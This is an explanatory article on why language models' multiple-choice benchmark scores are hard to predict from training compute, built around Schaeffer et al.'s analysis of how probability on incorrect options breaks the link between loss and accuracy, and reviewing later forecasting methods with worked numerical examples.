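# Why the abilities of frontier AI models are hard to predict from scale: the analysis of Schaeffer et al.

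## What forecasters want to predict, and the question the paper asked

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text. Developers have made such models more capable largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. Researchers can use a set of small models to forecast fairly closely how well a much larger one will predict ordinary text. They have had far less success forecasting the larger model's score on a particular test, such as one in school science, law or arithmetic. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation for the part of this gap that involves multiple-choice tests.

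### Loss, compute and scaling laws

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands, a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. After "She poured the tea into the", a good model gives a high probability to "cup", a lower one to "pot", and a tiny one to almost every other token.

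Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability the model assigns to the actual next token in the training text. The usual measure of progress is the pretraining loss, which is the average, over a large body of text, of the negative logarithm of that probability. A lower loss is better. A token assigned a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, a token assigned one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6, and a token predicted with certainty has a loss of zero. An average loss of 2.2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is about 11 percent.

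The other quantity a forecaster needs is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the estimate that most later work uses. Running a model forward over one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working backward, to find out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so for N parameters and D training tokens

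C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For example, Pythia-12B is the largest model in a public family that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Pythia* to study how models change with training and size. It has about 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion, or 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Strictly, N excludes the embedding parameters, which convert tokens to and from the numbers the model works on. Leaving them out lowers N to 11.3 billion and the estimate to 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP. The difference hardly matters, because forecasters usually compare models whose compute differs by factors of ten or a thousand.

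A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to smaller models and then use to predict some quantity for larger ones. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The gains are small but regular. Doubling the number of parameters, with enough data, multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and ten times the compute, well spent, lowers it by about 11 percent. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper behind the model Chinchilla, fitted a formula with a floor:

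L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its data became, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as parameters and tokens grow. Developers use the formula mainly to decide how to divide a fixed budget between a bigger model and more text.

Even loss cannot be predicted perfectly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on models larger than those used to fit it and found that the formula's errors grew as the gap in compute widened. Still, loss forecasts are accurate enough that companies use them to plan very expensive training runs.

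People want models that can answer questions or write working code, and they compare models by scores on tests of such tasks. What a trained model can do on a specific task is called a downstream capability, as opposed to its loss on general text. A developer who could forecast these capabilities could change the training data or method before paying for the full run. Economists and governments also want such forecasts for planning, and safety teams want warning of a dangerous skill before a model has it.

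A loss forecast does not supply this. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) explains why. The probability that a model gives to the right answer y after a question x is exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that answer. This loss has the same form as pretraining loss but not the same value. Pretraining loss is an average over every token of every document, and documents differ in how hard they are to predict. The question may also resemble nothing in the training text. So the average can fall steadily while the loss on one answer does not.

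### The dispute over emergent abilities, 2022 to 2024

By 2022, researchers had found many scores that did not follow the smooth curve of the loss. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Pythia-12B. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at about 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with around 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

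One case shows how badly extrapolation can mislead. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, even at their largest sizes, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had neither of the suggested changes, later scored above chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. More scale was enough, but the earlier scores were flat and gave no hint of the improvement.

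Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring rules contributed to the jumps. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores had not improved. They added that this neither explained the jumps nor let anyone predict where they would occur.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) took the suspicion much further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that many of the jumps came from the researcher's choice of metric and that the models themselves were improving smoothly. Suppose a sum has a five-token answer and earns credit only if every token is right. If the chance of each token being right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, and the tokens are independent (they are not quite, as the three acknowledged), the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, which looks like a sudden jump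 on a graph. The expected number of wrong tokens, however, falls in a straight line, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Multiple-choice accuracy distorts differently, because a question scores 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability among those offered and 0 otherwise. A model can therefore improve for a long time before its score changes. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had labeled by hand in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under either this metric or exact matching of the answer. The Brier score instead sums the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. When Schaeffer et al. rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers this way, the jumps disappeared. They also generated more arithmetic problems for the GPT-3 family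 and found that even its smallest models scored above chance. Earlier tests had too few problems to detect such low accuracy.

This was strong evidence about where many of the jumps came from. It was less useful to forecasters, who often need to predict performance on a metric that gives no partial credit. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a smooth curve on some other metric does not show when a model will start getting sums right. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the notion of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats it as an open question whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail metric but rises smoothly under a finer one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the 2022 definition alongside the 2023 objection.

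Du and colleagues tested the objection by training more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and comparing their scores on 12 tests with their pretraining loss. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese counterpart, and a set of school mathematics problems in two languages), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

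For the two exams, they repeated the analysis with continuous metrics, which should have removed the threshold if the 2023 argument fully explained it. The probability on the correct option still stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues pointed out that a better Brier score need not mean a better grasp of the task. A model that stops making confident random guesses among four options and spreads its probability evenly instead halves its expected Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning any answers. The threshold value of 2.2 depends on their training text and how they tokenized it, and would be different elsewhere. Wherever the threshold lies, a forecaster who can only afford to train models that are still above it will see flat performance and have no trend to extrapolate.

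Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, got further by asking for less. They trained 104 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and forecast in two steps, first from compute to loss and then from loss to the average error over 17 tests. The first step worked well: they predicted the loss of a model to within 0.7 percent from experiments that used 300 times less compute. For the second they used the formula

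Err(L) = ε − k × exp(−γL),

with ε, k and γ fitted to the data. Using a twentieth of the compute of their 6.9-billion-parameter model, they predicted its average error to within 0.05 percent of the true value when the training text was a collection called RedPajama, and to within 2.94 percent in the worst of three training sets. Single tests were another matter. For the RedPajama model the forecast for HellaSwag, a test of commonsense completions, missed by 26 percent, and with the other two training sets it missed by about 80.

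The 0.05 percent error somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest model out of the second fit, the error rose to 10.64 percent. They had also chosen the 17 tests because at least one fairly small model scored ten points above chance on each, which excluded most of the cases that Wei and Du had found troublesome. Even with both caveats, the average is easier to predict than single tests, which makes sense if errors on different tests partly cancel. An accurate prediction of the average is not much help to someone worried about one particular skill.

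The best-known successful forecasts of the time were OpenAI's for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company's staff predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They also used models with at most a thousandth of its compute to predict how often it would write correct programs for problems in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. They assumed that the negative of the average log pass rate falls as a power law in compute. They registered the predictions before training ended, so they could not have fitted the curve to GPT-4's results. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one they plotted, and nearly as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

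OpenAI could apply the method only to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, given enough attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. The method therefore could not predict a skill that the small models lacked entirely. OpenAI also reported a test on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend, and conceded that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

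### The question and the answer

By mid-2024, forecasters could predict loss, averages over many tests, and pass rates on one carefully chosen set of programming problems. They still had difficulty predicting scores on individual multiple-choice tests, and replacing accuracy with a continuous metric had not reliably helped. Schaeffer and colleagues asked why these scores remained hard to predict.

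Three of the nine authors, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, had written the 2023 paper on metrics. They worked at Stanford University, as did Gabriel Mukobi and Varun Madan. Hailey Schoelkopf and Stella Biderman, who had led the work on Pythia, were at the research group EleutherAI. Adam Ibrahim was at the Mila institute in Montreal, and Herbie Bradley was at the University of Cambridge. They posted the paper as a preprint in June 2024 and revised it in February 2025. The conference version (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) appeared under the same title in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025.

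Schaeffer et al. answer that a multiple-choice score depends on the probability a model gives to both the right answer and the particular wrong answers listed with it. Pretraining loss does not track those wrong answers, so forecasting the score requires predicting how the probability of each one changes with scale, which nobody had been doing. This partly corrects the 2023 paper, because the Brier score, though smooth, also depends on the wrong answers.

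Schaeffer et al. wrote that "many factors are certainly responsible" and presented theirs as one of them. They demonstrated it on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five families of openly available models, none with more than 13 billion parameters. They did not test written answers, computer programs or longer tasks, and left open how far the finding applies to these.

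## How losses become a multiple-choice score, and where the link to scale weakens

Evaluators often score a language model on a multiple-choice test from the probabilities it gives to the listed answers, without having it write anything. The calculation has only a few steps, and Schaeffer and colleagues examined them one at a time to find where the score stops tracking training compute.

### Scoring one question

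Suppose a test asks "Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?" and offers the options carbon dioxide (the correct choice), oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen. The program gives the model the question and calculates the model's probability for each option as the next text. Most answers are longer than one token, so the program multiplies the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. If a small model gives "carbon" a probability of 0.0125 and gives "dioxide" a probability of 0.8 after "carbon", the whole answer has a probability of 0.01.

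This is the answer's probability over the vocabulary, or p-vocab, because the answer competes with every other text the model could produce. In practice the program adds logarithms instead of multiplying:

log p-vocab(answer) = Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

This sum is the log likelihood of the answer. With its sign reversed it is the loss on that answer, here 4.61.

A model can favor the right answer and still give it a probability of only one percent, because it has not seen the list of options and also gives probability to "CO2", "sunlight" and many other continuations. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) drew attention to how a correct answer loses probability to other wordings of itself, as "computer" does to "PC". If the small model gives the right answer 0.01, oxygen 0.004 and the other two gases 0.003 each, the four options have a total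 probability of 0.02, and the other 98 percent lies outside the list.

The program now discards that 98 percent and rescales the rest so that it adds up to 1. The result is the probability among the choices:

p-choices(correct) = p-vocab(correct) / Σ p-vocab(option i),

where the sum runs over all the options, including the correct one. For carbon dioxide this gives 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.50. Oxygen gets 0.20, and nitrogen and hydrogen get 0.15 each.

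From here the evaluator can calculate either of two common scores. Accuracy is 1, because carbon dioxide has the highest probability of the four. The Brier score, with 1 as the target for carbon dioxide and 0 for the other gases, is

(0.50 − 1)² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.335.

A larger model from the same family might double the probability of the correct answer to 0.02. But suppose it has also learned a strong association between plants and oxygen, and assigns "oxygen" a probability of 0.03.

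| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| p-vocab, carbon dioxide (correct) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| p-vocab, oxygen | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| p-vocab, nitrogen | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| p-vocab, hydrogen | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Loss on the correct answer (lower is better) | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| p-choices, carbon dioxide | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.335 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The loss on the correct answer improved, and every test score got worse. Rewriting the formula for p-choices shows how this can happen. Let d be the log probability of the correct choice minus that of one incorrect choice. Then

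p-choices(correct) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−d)),

with the sum running over the incorrect choices. Only the gaps between the correct choice and its rivals matter. If more training made all four gases ten times as probable, p-choices would not change at all. Accuracy depends on just one gap, the margin between the correct choice and the most probable incorrect one, which in the example goes from 0.92 to −0.41. A forecaster who knows exactly how the loss on the correct answer will fall still cannot calculate any of these gaps.

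### The experiment

To see how much this matters in real models, Schaeffer and colleagues tested their five model families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on the twelve benchmarks, which cover school science, mathematics, reading comprehension and common sense. One of the benchmarks is MMLU, whose subjects they analyzed separately. They used EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, with its default settings to make their scores comparable with earlier work. They kept the score on every question, whereas most evaluations report only the average over a benchmark.

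Schaeffer et al. arranged the models into six series by training compute. Two of these, Pythia (14 million to 12 billion parameters) and Cerebras-GPT (111 million to 13 billion), include models of different sizes. Each of the other four consists of copies of a single model that its developers saved during training, so more compute means longer training, not a larger model. The series for Amber, an LLM360 model with 7 billion parameters, has 13 such copies, the first saved before training began and the last after 1.26 trillion tokens.

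For each question in each series, they calculated the correlation between score and compute using three standard measures, each of which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's is highest when the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's compares only the models' ranks by compute and by score, so it equals 1 whenever the score always rises with compute, even if the rise isn't linear. Kendall's also uses only order, and is based on how often the model with more compute has the higher score when models are compared in pairs.

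On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult grade-school science questions, about 90 percent of questions in every model family had a score-compute correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log likelihood of the correct choice. Converting log likelihoods to p-vocab keeps the models in the same order, so it cannot affect the two rank-based correlation measures. The large drop came at the next step, p-choices, where only about 40 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Using the Brier score instead of p-choices changed little, but using accuracy lowered the correlations further.

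The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. For most benchmarks and most model families, log likelihood was the metric most closely related to compute, followed by p-vocab, p-choices, the Brier score and accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this order using four summary statistics for each set of correlations, including the mean and the median, and the three correlation measures gave consistent results. INCITE behaved somewhat differently from the other families, and the researchers speculated that its training text had contained some of the test questions.

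### What happens to the incorrect choices

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined the probability of the incorrect choices. As compute increased, it tended to rise along with the probability of the correct choice, but the two were only loosely related. Among cases with the same p-vocab for the correct choice, the probability of the incorrect ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

It makes sense that both should rise, because a model that has learned more about language will recognize that a question about a gas calls for the name of a gas, which makes all four options more probable. An earlier experiment by Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), reported in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed that this kind of knowledge is separate from knowing which option is right. They gave six models different parts of MMLU questions. Showing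 the options without the question raised the total probability on them from about 0 to 67 percent on average. Adding the question raised this total by only 3 percentage points, but accuracy by 12. For GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, the prompts that produced the highest total probability on the options tended to give the lowest accuracy.

Wiegreffe and colleagues varied the prompt, not the amount of training, so their result is only suggestive here, but it raises a doubt about the 90 percent figure. Some of the steady rise in log likelihood may come from models getting better at producing the right kind of answer. Dividing the correct option's probability by the total for all the options removes any part of the rise that the options share. The remaining change is less regular but closer to what the test is meant to measure.

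Part of the irregularity is systematic. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the answer probabilities of 189 models on 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. They estimated each model's overall ability and fitted curves for how the probability of each option changes with ability. On one ARC Challenge question whose answer is the Sun, for example, models with partial knowledge tend to favor "Saturn". On average, knowing which incorrect option a model picked roughly doubled the information a question gave about the model's ability. Using only the questions each model got wrong, they ranked the models in nearly the same order as with the full data (Spearman correlation 0.94).

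So the probability of a particular wrong answer changes systematically with ability, which is encouraging for forecasting. But Fei and colleagues fitted their curves to weak and strong models together. Finding a pattern across the whole range is easier than predicting, from the weak models alone, that the probability of "Saturn" will soon rise and later fall.

Their work also complicates the argument about p-vocab. They showed the models the options and had them answer with a letter, and only 0.56 percent of the probability fell on anything other than the listed letters. Dividing p-vocab by the total probability on those letters, which gives p-choices, therefore changes it very little. Any probability that one letter gains must come almost entirely from the others, so the log likelihood of the correct letter already depends on the incorrect choices.

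The contrast that Schaeffer and colleagues drew is therefore sharpest when the model does not see the options. By default, the Evaluation Harness hides them for ARC Challenge but shows them for MMLU and scores the letters. MMLU still followed the general pattern, possibly because of the models used. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that stronger models put nearly all their probability on the listed letters without a worked example, while others did so only after seeing one. Small models given no example may still put much of their probability outside those letters.

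### How much the correlations show

Schaeffer and colleagues also plotted p-choices against accuracy. They noted that above 0.5, accuracy must be 1, since no other option can be as probable. They also wrote that below 0.5, p-choices contains little information about accuracy, which is too strong. With four options, if the correct one has a probability below 0.25, at least one other must be above 0.25, so accuracy is 0. Accuracy is uncertain only between 0.25 and 0.5. The larger model in the example is in this range. It got the question wrong at 0.33, but would have been right if the remaining 0.67 had been spread evenly over the other three gases. With two options, p-choices fully determines accuracy. Two of the twelve benchmarks, PIQA and WinoGrande, have only two options per question.

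A score can also be predictable even when its correlation with compute is low. If only the largest of eight models gets a question right, the score changes just once as compute increases, but its Spearman correlation with compute is only 0.58 because the other seven models are tied. Even if the change comes exactly halfway along, the correlation is only 0.87. If all eight models get the question right, the correlation is undefined, though a constant score is easy to forecast. Part of the drop in correlation from p-choices to accuracy may therefore come from using correlation to judge a score that can only be 0 or 1.

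Ties cannot explain the earlier and larger drop, because p-choices can take any value between 0 and 1. If p-choices rose with every increase in compute, the Spearman correlation would be 1, whether the rises were small or large. So on most ARC Challenge questions, p-choices did not rise consistently with compute.

It might still have fallen steadily on some of them, as it did for the plant question. A correlation of −0.9 is as useful to a forecaster as one of 0.9, but a question with that correlation falls below the 0.75 threshold. One of the four summary statistics does rate perfect negative correlation highly, but only when the whole benchmark moves that way. A benchmark that mixed steadily rising and steadily falling questions would score badly on all four. The published summaries do not separate steadily falling questions from those with no trend.

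The p-choices score remained linked to compute. Its Spearman correlation with compute was above 0.75 in 40 percent of cases, whereas a score unrelated to compute would exceed that threshold only about 2 percent of the time in a series of eight models.

### The limits of the experiment

Schaeffer and colleagues already had the scores of every model in each series when they measured how those scores related to compute. They did not run a backtest, which would have meant fitting a law to the smaller models and checking its forecast against the larger ones. They acknowledged this and said that a useful method should identify well in advance the points at which accuracy will change. Their experiment shows where a forecaster should expect difficulty, but not how large the errors would be. It also concerns single questions, and some of the irregularity may cancel out in a benchmark's average. *Revisiting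 the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports fitting such averages with a simple law for models of up to 17 billion parameters.

Schaeffer et al. studied only tests scored from log likelihoods. When a model writes out its answer, there is no fixed list of incorrect choices to compare with the correct one. They suggested that scoring written answers may involve similar steps that weaken the link between loss and performance, but left this for others to investigate. They also cited evidence that a model's multiple-choice scores often disagree with the answers it writes freely.

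The models were also small for 2024. The one with the most training compute, OLMo-7B after 2.4 trillion tokens, had used about 10^23 FLOP. Google's PaLM had used 25 times as much two years earlier. This matters most for MMLU, because the models that Wei and colleagues examined did much better than guessing only once training compute reached 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Most of the models in the experiment were probably still close to guessing on that exam. When a model has not learned the answer, small changes in training can easily shift probability from one option to another, so the link between p-choices and compute may be stronger among models that have learned the subject.

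## Forecasting a multiple-choice score: the proposed remedies and how they have fared

If a score depends on the wrong answers, a forecaster can either predict them or find a measure that doesn't depend on them. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested both. Their June 2024 preprint lists four pieces of advice, though the 2025 version omits the list. Evaluators should work out how a metric transforms the model's raw outputs before expecting it to follow a trend. They should not trust a metric just because it is continuous, since p-choices and the Brier score are continuous and still follow compute poorly. Developers who want a predictable signal "should perhaps" track p-vocab, the probability of the correct choice out of all possible text. And researchers should design tests for their purpose, so that tests meant for forecasting give predictable scores.

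Tracking p-vocab is the easiest of these remedies to follow, but it does not make accuracy easier to predict. In the plant question example, the correct answer's p-vocab doubled, yet the model went from right to wrong. Only a p-vocab above 0.5 guarantees a correct answer, and a model that has not seen the options rarely gives one wording that much probability. Tracking p-vocab may be enough for a developer choosing between two sets of training text, but not for someone who needs to know whether a model will pass an exam.

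Redesigning a test has a similar drawback. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) scored their models on the text of each answer, with the options hidden, because models cannot reliably answer with a letter until they have several billion parameters. This gave them a usable trend among small models, but they also wanted to extend their method to the letter format, which they thought better reflected what larger models can do.

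### A trend for each incorrect choice

Both versions of the paper by Schaeffer et al. propose a more ambitious remedy but do not test it. For each question, a forecaster would fit a curve to the probability of every option, including the incorrect ones, and extend the curves to the larger model. The forecaster would then predict that the larger model will choose the option with the highest predicted probability.

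A test with 1,000 four-option questions would need 4,000 curves, each fitted to perhaps eight models. If the predicted log probabilities had independent errors of about 0.5 each, the predicted margin between two options would be off by about 0.7. The margins in the plant example were 0.92 and −0.41, so an error of that size could easily reverse the predicted result. Fitting the gap between two options directly would help somewhat, since it removes any rise they share.

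The curves that Fei and colleagues fitted to 189 models suggest what such trends might look like. In the simplest version of their model, each option has a slope a and a starting level c, and the gap in log probability between the correct choice and incorrect choice k is a straight line in the model's ability θ:

d = (a_correct − a_k) × θ + (c_correct − c_k).

If ability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, a forecaster could extend each line and see where it crosses zero. To test their full model, Fei and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers at a time and predicted which option each AI model had chosen. Their predictions were correct 71 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the best method that used only whether answers were right or wrong.

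The straight lines alone were correct about 67 percent of the time. The rest of the improvement came from describing each model's response patterns, such as how confident it tends to be, which answer positions it favors and how it answers when a question is too hard. This last pattern is a particular problem for forecasting because many questions are too hard for the small models a forecaster has the budget to train. A small model's wrong answer may reflect a bias toward option B and give little indication of which wrong answer a larger model would choose.

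Bhagia and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They normally forecast from the loss on the correct answer, but they also tried a loss that takes the incorrect answers into account. For a 13-billion-parameter model, this raised the error on MMLU from 0.7 to 20 percent of the actual score, and the error on HellaSwag from 2.5 to 10.5 percent. It helped on some smaller tests, cutting the error on ARC Easy from 11.4 to 6.2 percent. MMLU and HellaSwag have about five times as many questions as the others, so chance is a less likely explanation for the failures there. However, this loss combines all the options and questions in a benchmark into one number, so we can't conclude from its poor results whether separate curves for each wrong answer would work.

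### Why a benchmark can be more predictable than its questions

Forecasters usually want the score on a whole benchmark. Schaeffer et al. argued in the 2025 version of their paper that fluctuations on incorrect choices do not average out across questions, but whether this is right depends on what is being averaged.

Two models can have the same average probability on the correct choice but different accuracies. Suppose they take a test with two options per question. The first gives the correct choice a p-choices of 0.6 on every question, so every margin is 0.41 and its accuracy is 100 percent. The second gives the correct choice 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the rest. Its average is also 0.6, but its margins are 2.20 and −0.85, and its accuracy is 50 percent. The average margin is also misleading here, because it is higher for the second model, which is less accurate.

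Accuracy is the share of questions with a margin above zero, so a forecaster needs the distribution of margins. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and each tenfold increase in compute raises their mean by 1. As the mean rises from −1 to 0, 1 and 2, accuracy rises from 31 to 50, 69 and 84 percent. This forecast can work even if margins on individual questions change erratically, as long as the overall distribution moves smoothly.

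If each margin also has an independent random fluctuation, also with a standard deviation of 2, the overall spread grows to 2.83, and the accuracy at a mean of 1 falls from 69 to 64 percent. The fluctuations lower the score instead of averaging out. But if their size stays the same or changes gradually, the score still follows a smooth curve, which a forecaster can fit without knowing which questions will change. Fluctuations shared by many questions are harder to forecast. For example, new training text that makes one popular misconception more probable could lower the margins on a whole group of questions at once.

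There is good evidence that measures averaged over a whole benchmark often predict its accuracy well. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple, compared benchmark accuracy with several other measures, including the log probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. Across the models studied, an S-shaped function of nearly any of these measures explained more than 95 percent of the variation in accuracy. This relationship is much closer than the weak correlations on single questions would suggest, although all the models came from one training recipe.

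### Forecasting in two steps or one

Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict the scores of two models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text. Training the ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the two target models.

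One method forecasts accuracy in two steps. A Chinchilla-type formula predicts the loss on the correct answers from the number of parameters and training tokens, and an S-shaped curve then converts this loss into accuracy. Neither formula includes the probabilities of the incorrect choices. The S-shaped curve captures their average effect, so the method works if the relationship between the loss on correct answers and the margins between correct and incorrect choices stays the same in larger models.

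On MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, the forecasts were within 2 points of the actual accuracy for both targets. The average error over all eight tests was about 4 points. The eight exclude BoolQ and WinoGrande because the small models' results on those two were too noisy.

The errors sometimes came mainly from predicting the loss, although Schaeffer et al. would lead one to suspect the conversion from loss to accuracy. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted loss on CommonsenseQA was off by 11.7 percent. Given the true loss, the second step predicted accuracy to within 1 percent, so nearly all of the error came from forecasting the loss on the correct answer. On OpenBookQA, the error was 1.3 percent in the loss and 8.2 percent in the conversion to accuracy. Incorrect choices may explain the OpenBookQA result, but that benchmark also has only 500 questions, few enough for chance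 to move a score by a couple of points.

Bhagia and colleagues also found that the conversion from loss to accuracy tended to have larger errors on tests where the loss varied more over the last ten saved copies of the largest of their small models. The correlation was 0.82 over ten tests for the 7-billion-parameter target. A forecaster can measure this variation before training the large model and use it as a warning sign.

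Krajewski and colleagues (2025) skipped the intermediate loss and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−log Q = A/C^α.

Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are fitted separately for each test. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy was first corrected for guessing by subtracting the chance score and dividing by 1 minus the chance score. A corrected score of 0 means chance-level accuracy, and 1 means every answer is right.

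Suppose a model family has corrected scores of 0.30 at 10^20 FLOP and 0.45 at 10^21 on a test with four options, which correspond to actual scores of 47.5 and 59 percent. The negative logarithms of the corrected scores are 1.20 and 0.80, so ten times more compute multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.66. If that ratio holds, it will be 0.53 at 10^22 FLOP, which gives a corrected score of 0.59 and an actual score of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.59, or 69 percent.

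The curve is S-shaped. Extended backward, it gives about 30 percent at 10^18 FLOP and 26 percent at 10^17, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25 percent on average, their method therefore can't be used until some models score at least 30 percent.

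In the backtest, they fitted the law to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The mean absolute error over 12 tests was about 2 points. On the six multiple-choice tests, the error averaged 1.5 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ to 3 on HellaSwag. In the example above, 6.7 times more compute would raise the score by about 9 points from its value at 10^21 FLOP. The forecasts were therefore clearly better than assuming no change, but they extrapolated only modestly beyond the compute used for fitting.

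Krajewski and colleagues also tried two-step methods on their own models and found average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct law. They attributed the difference to errors in the first step that grow in the second. Bhagia and colleagues, however, had found two-step prediction more accurate. Their average error exceeded 30 points when they predicted accuracy in one step from parameters and tokens.

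The most likely reason is that the ladder forecasts extrapolated much further. By the usual estimate, the largest model in the ladder used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the two targets used roughly 80 and 200 times as much. Krajewski and colleagues had models at dozens of compute levels and extrapolated less than a tenth as far. Their results are good evidence for the simpler law when a forecaster already has fairly large models, but they don't show which approach is better across a 100-fold increase in compute.

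The basic law also assumes a fixed ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers often train on far more text, so Krajewski and colleagues fitted a second version with separate terms for parameters and tokens. Its mean error was 1.8 points on models held out of the fit, including those trained with the most compute and those with the highest ratio, 160 tokens per parameter.

### Why other researchers found few regular trends

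Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined the 46 tests on which Gadre and colleagues had scored their models and found regular scaling on only 18 (39 percent). On the others, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated erratically, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

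This is compatible with the success of the direct law, partly because of what they counted as regular. Accuracy had to follow a straight line when plotted against an exponential transformation of the loss on general text. They classed S-shaped curves as irregular, under the label "breakthrough" scaling, but the direct law is itself S-shaped, so it might fit some of their irregular tests well. It certainly would not fit others, because it always predicts improvement with more compute.

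The tests also differed. Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular ones and kept the training recipe fixed. The 46 included tasks from BIG-Bench, and the models were trained on several different sets of text. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledged that scores on composite tests like those in BIG-Bench can look step-like or change direction, and that their own trends depend on the training text. When they trained models only on general web text, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

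Lourie and colleagues showed that small changes in an experiment can change the trend. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the experiments by Gadre and colleagues, but followed a clean curve when another group used different prompts, models and numbers of answer options. BoolQ appeared to have no trend in the second group's results only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a scaling law that worked for one developer's models will work for another's.

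The 39 percent figure describes the shapes of the curves. It is not a success rate for forecasts, since Lourie and colleagues did not fit the curves to small models and check them against larger ones.

### Scoring a model on a written solution

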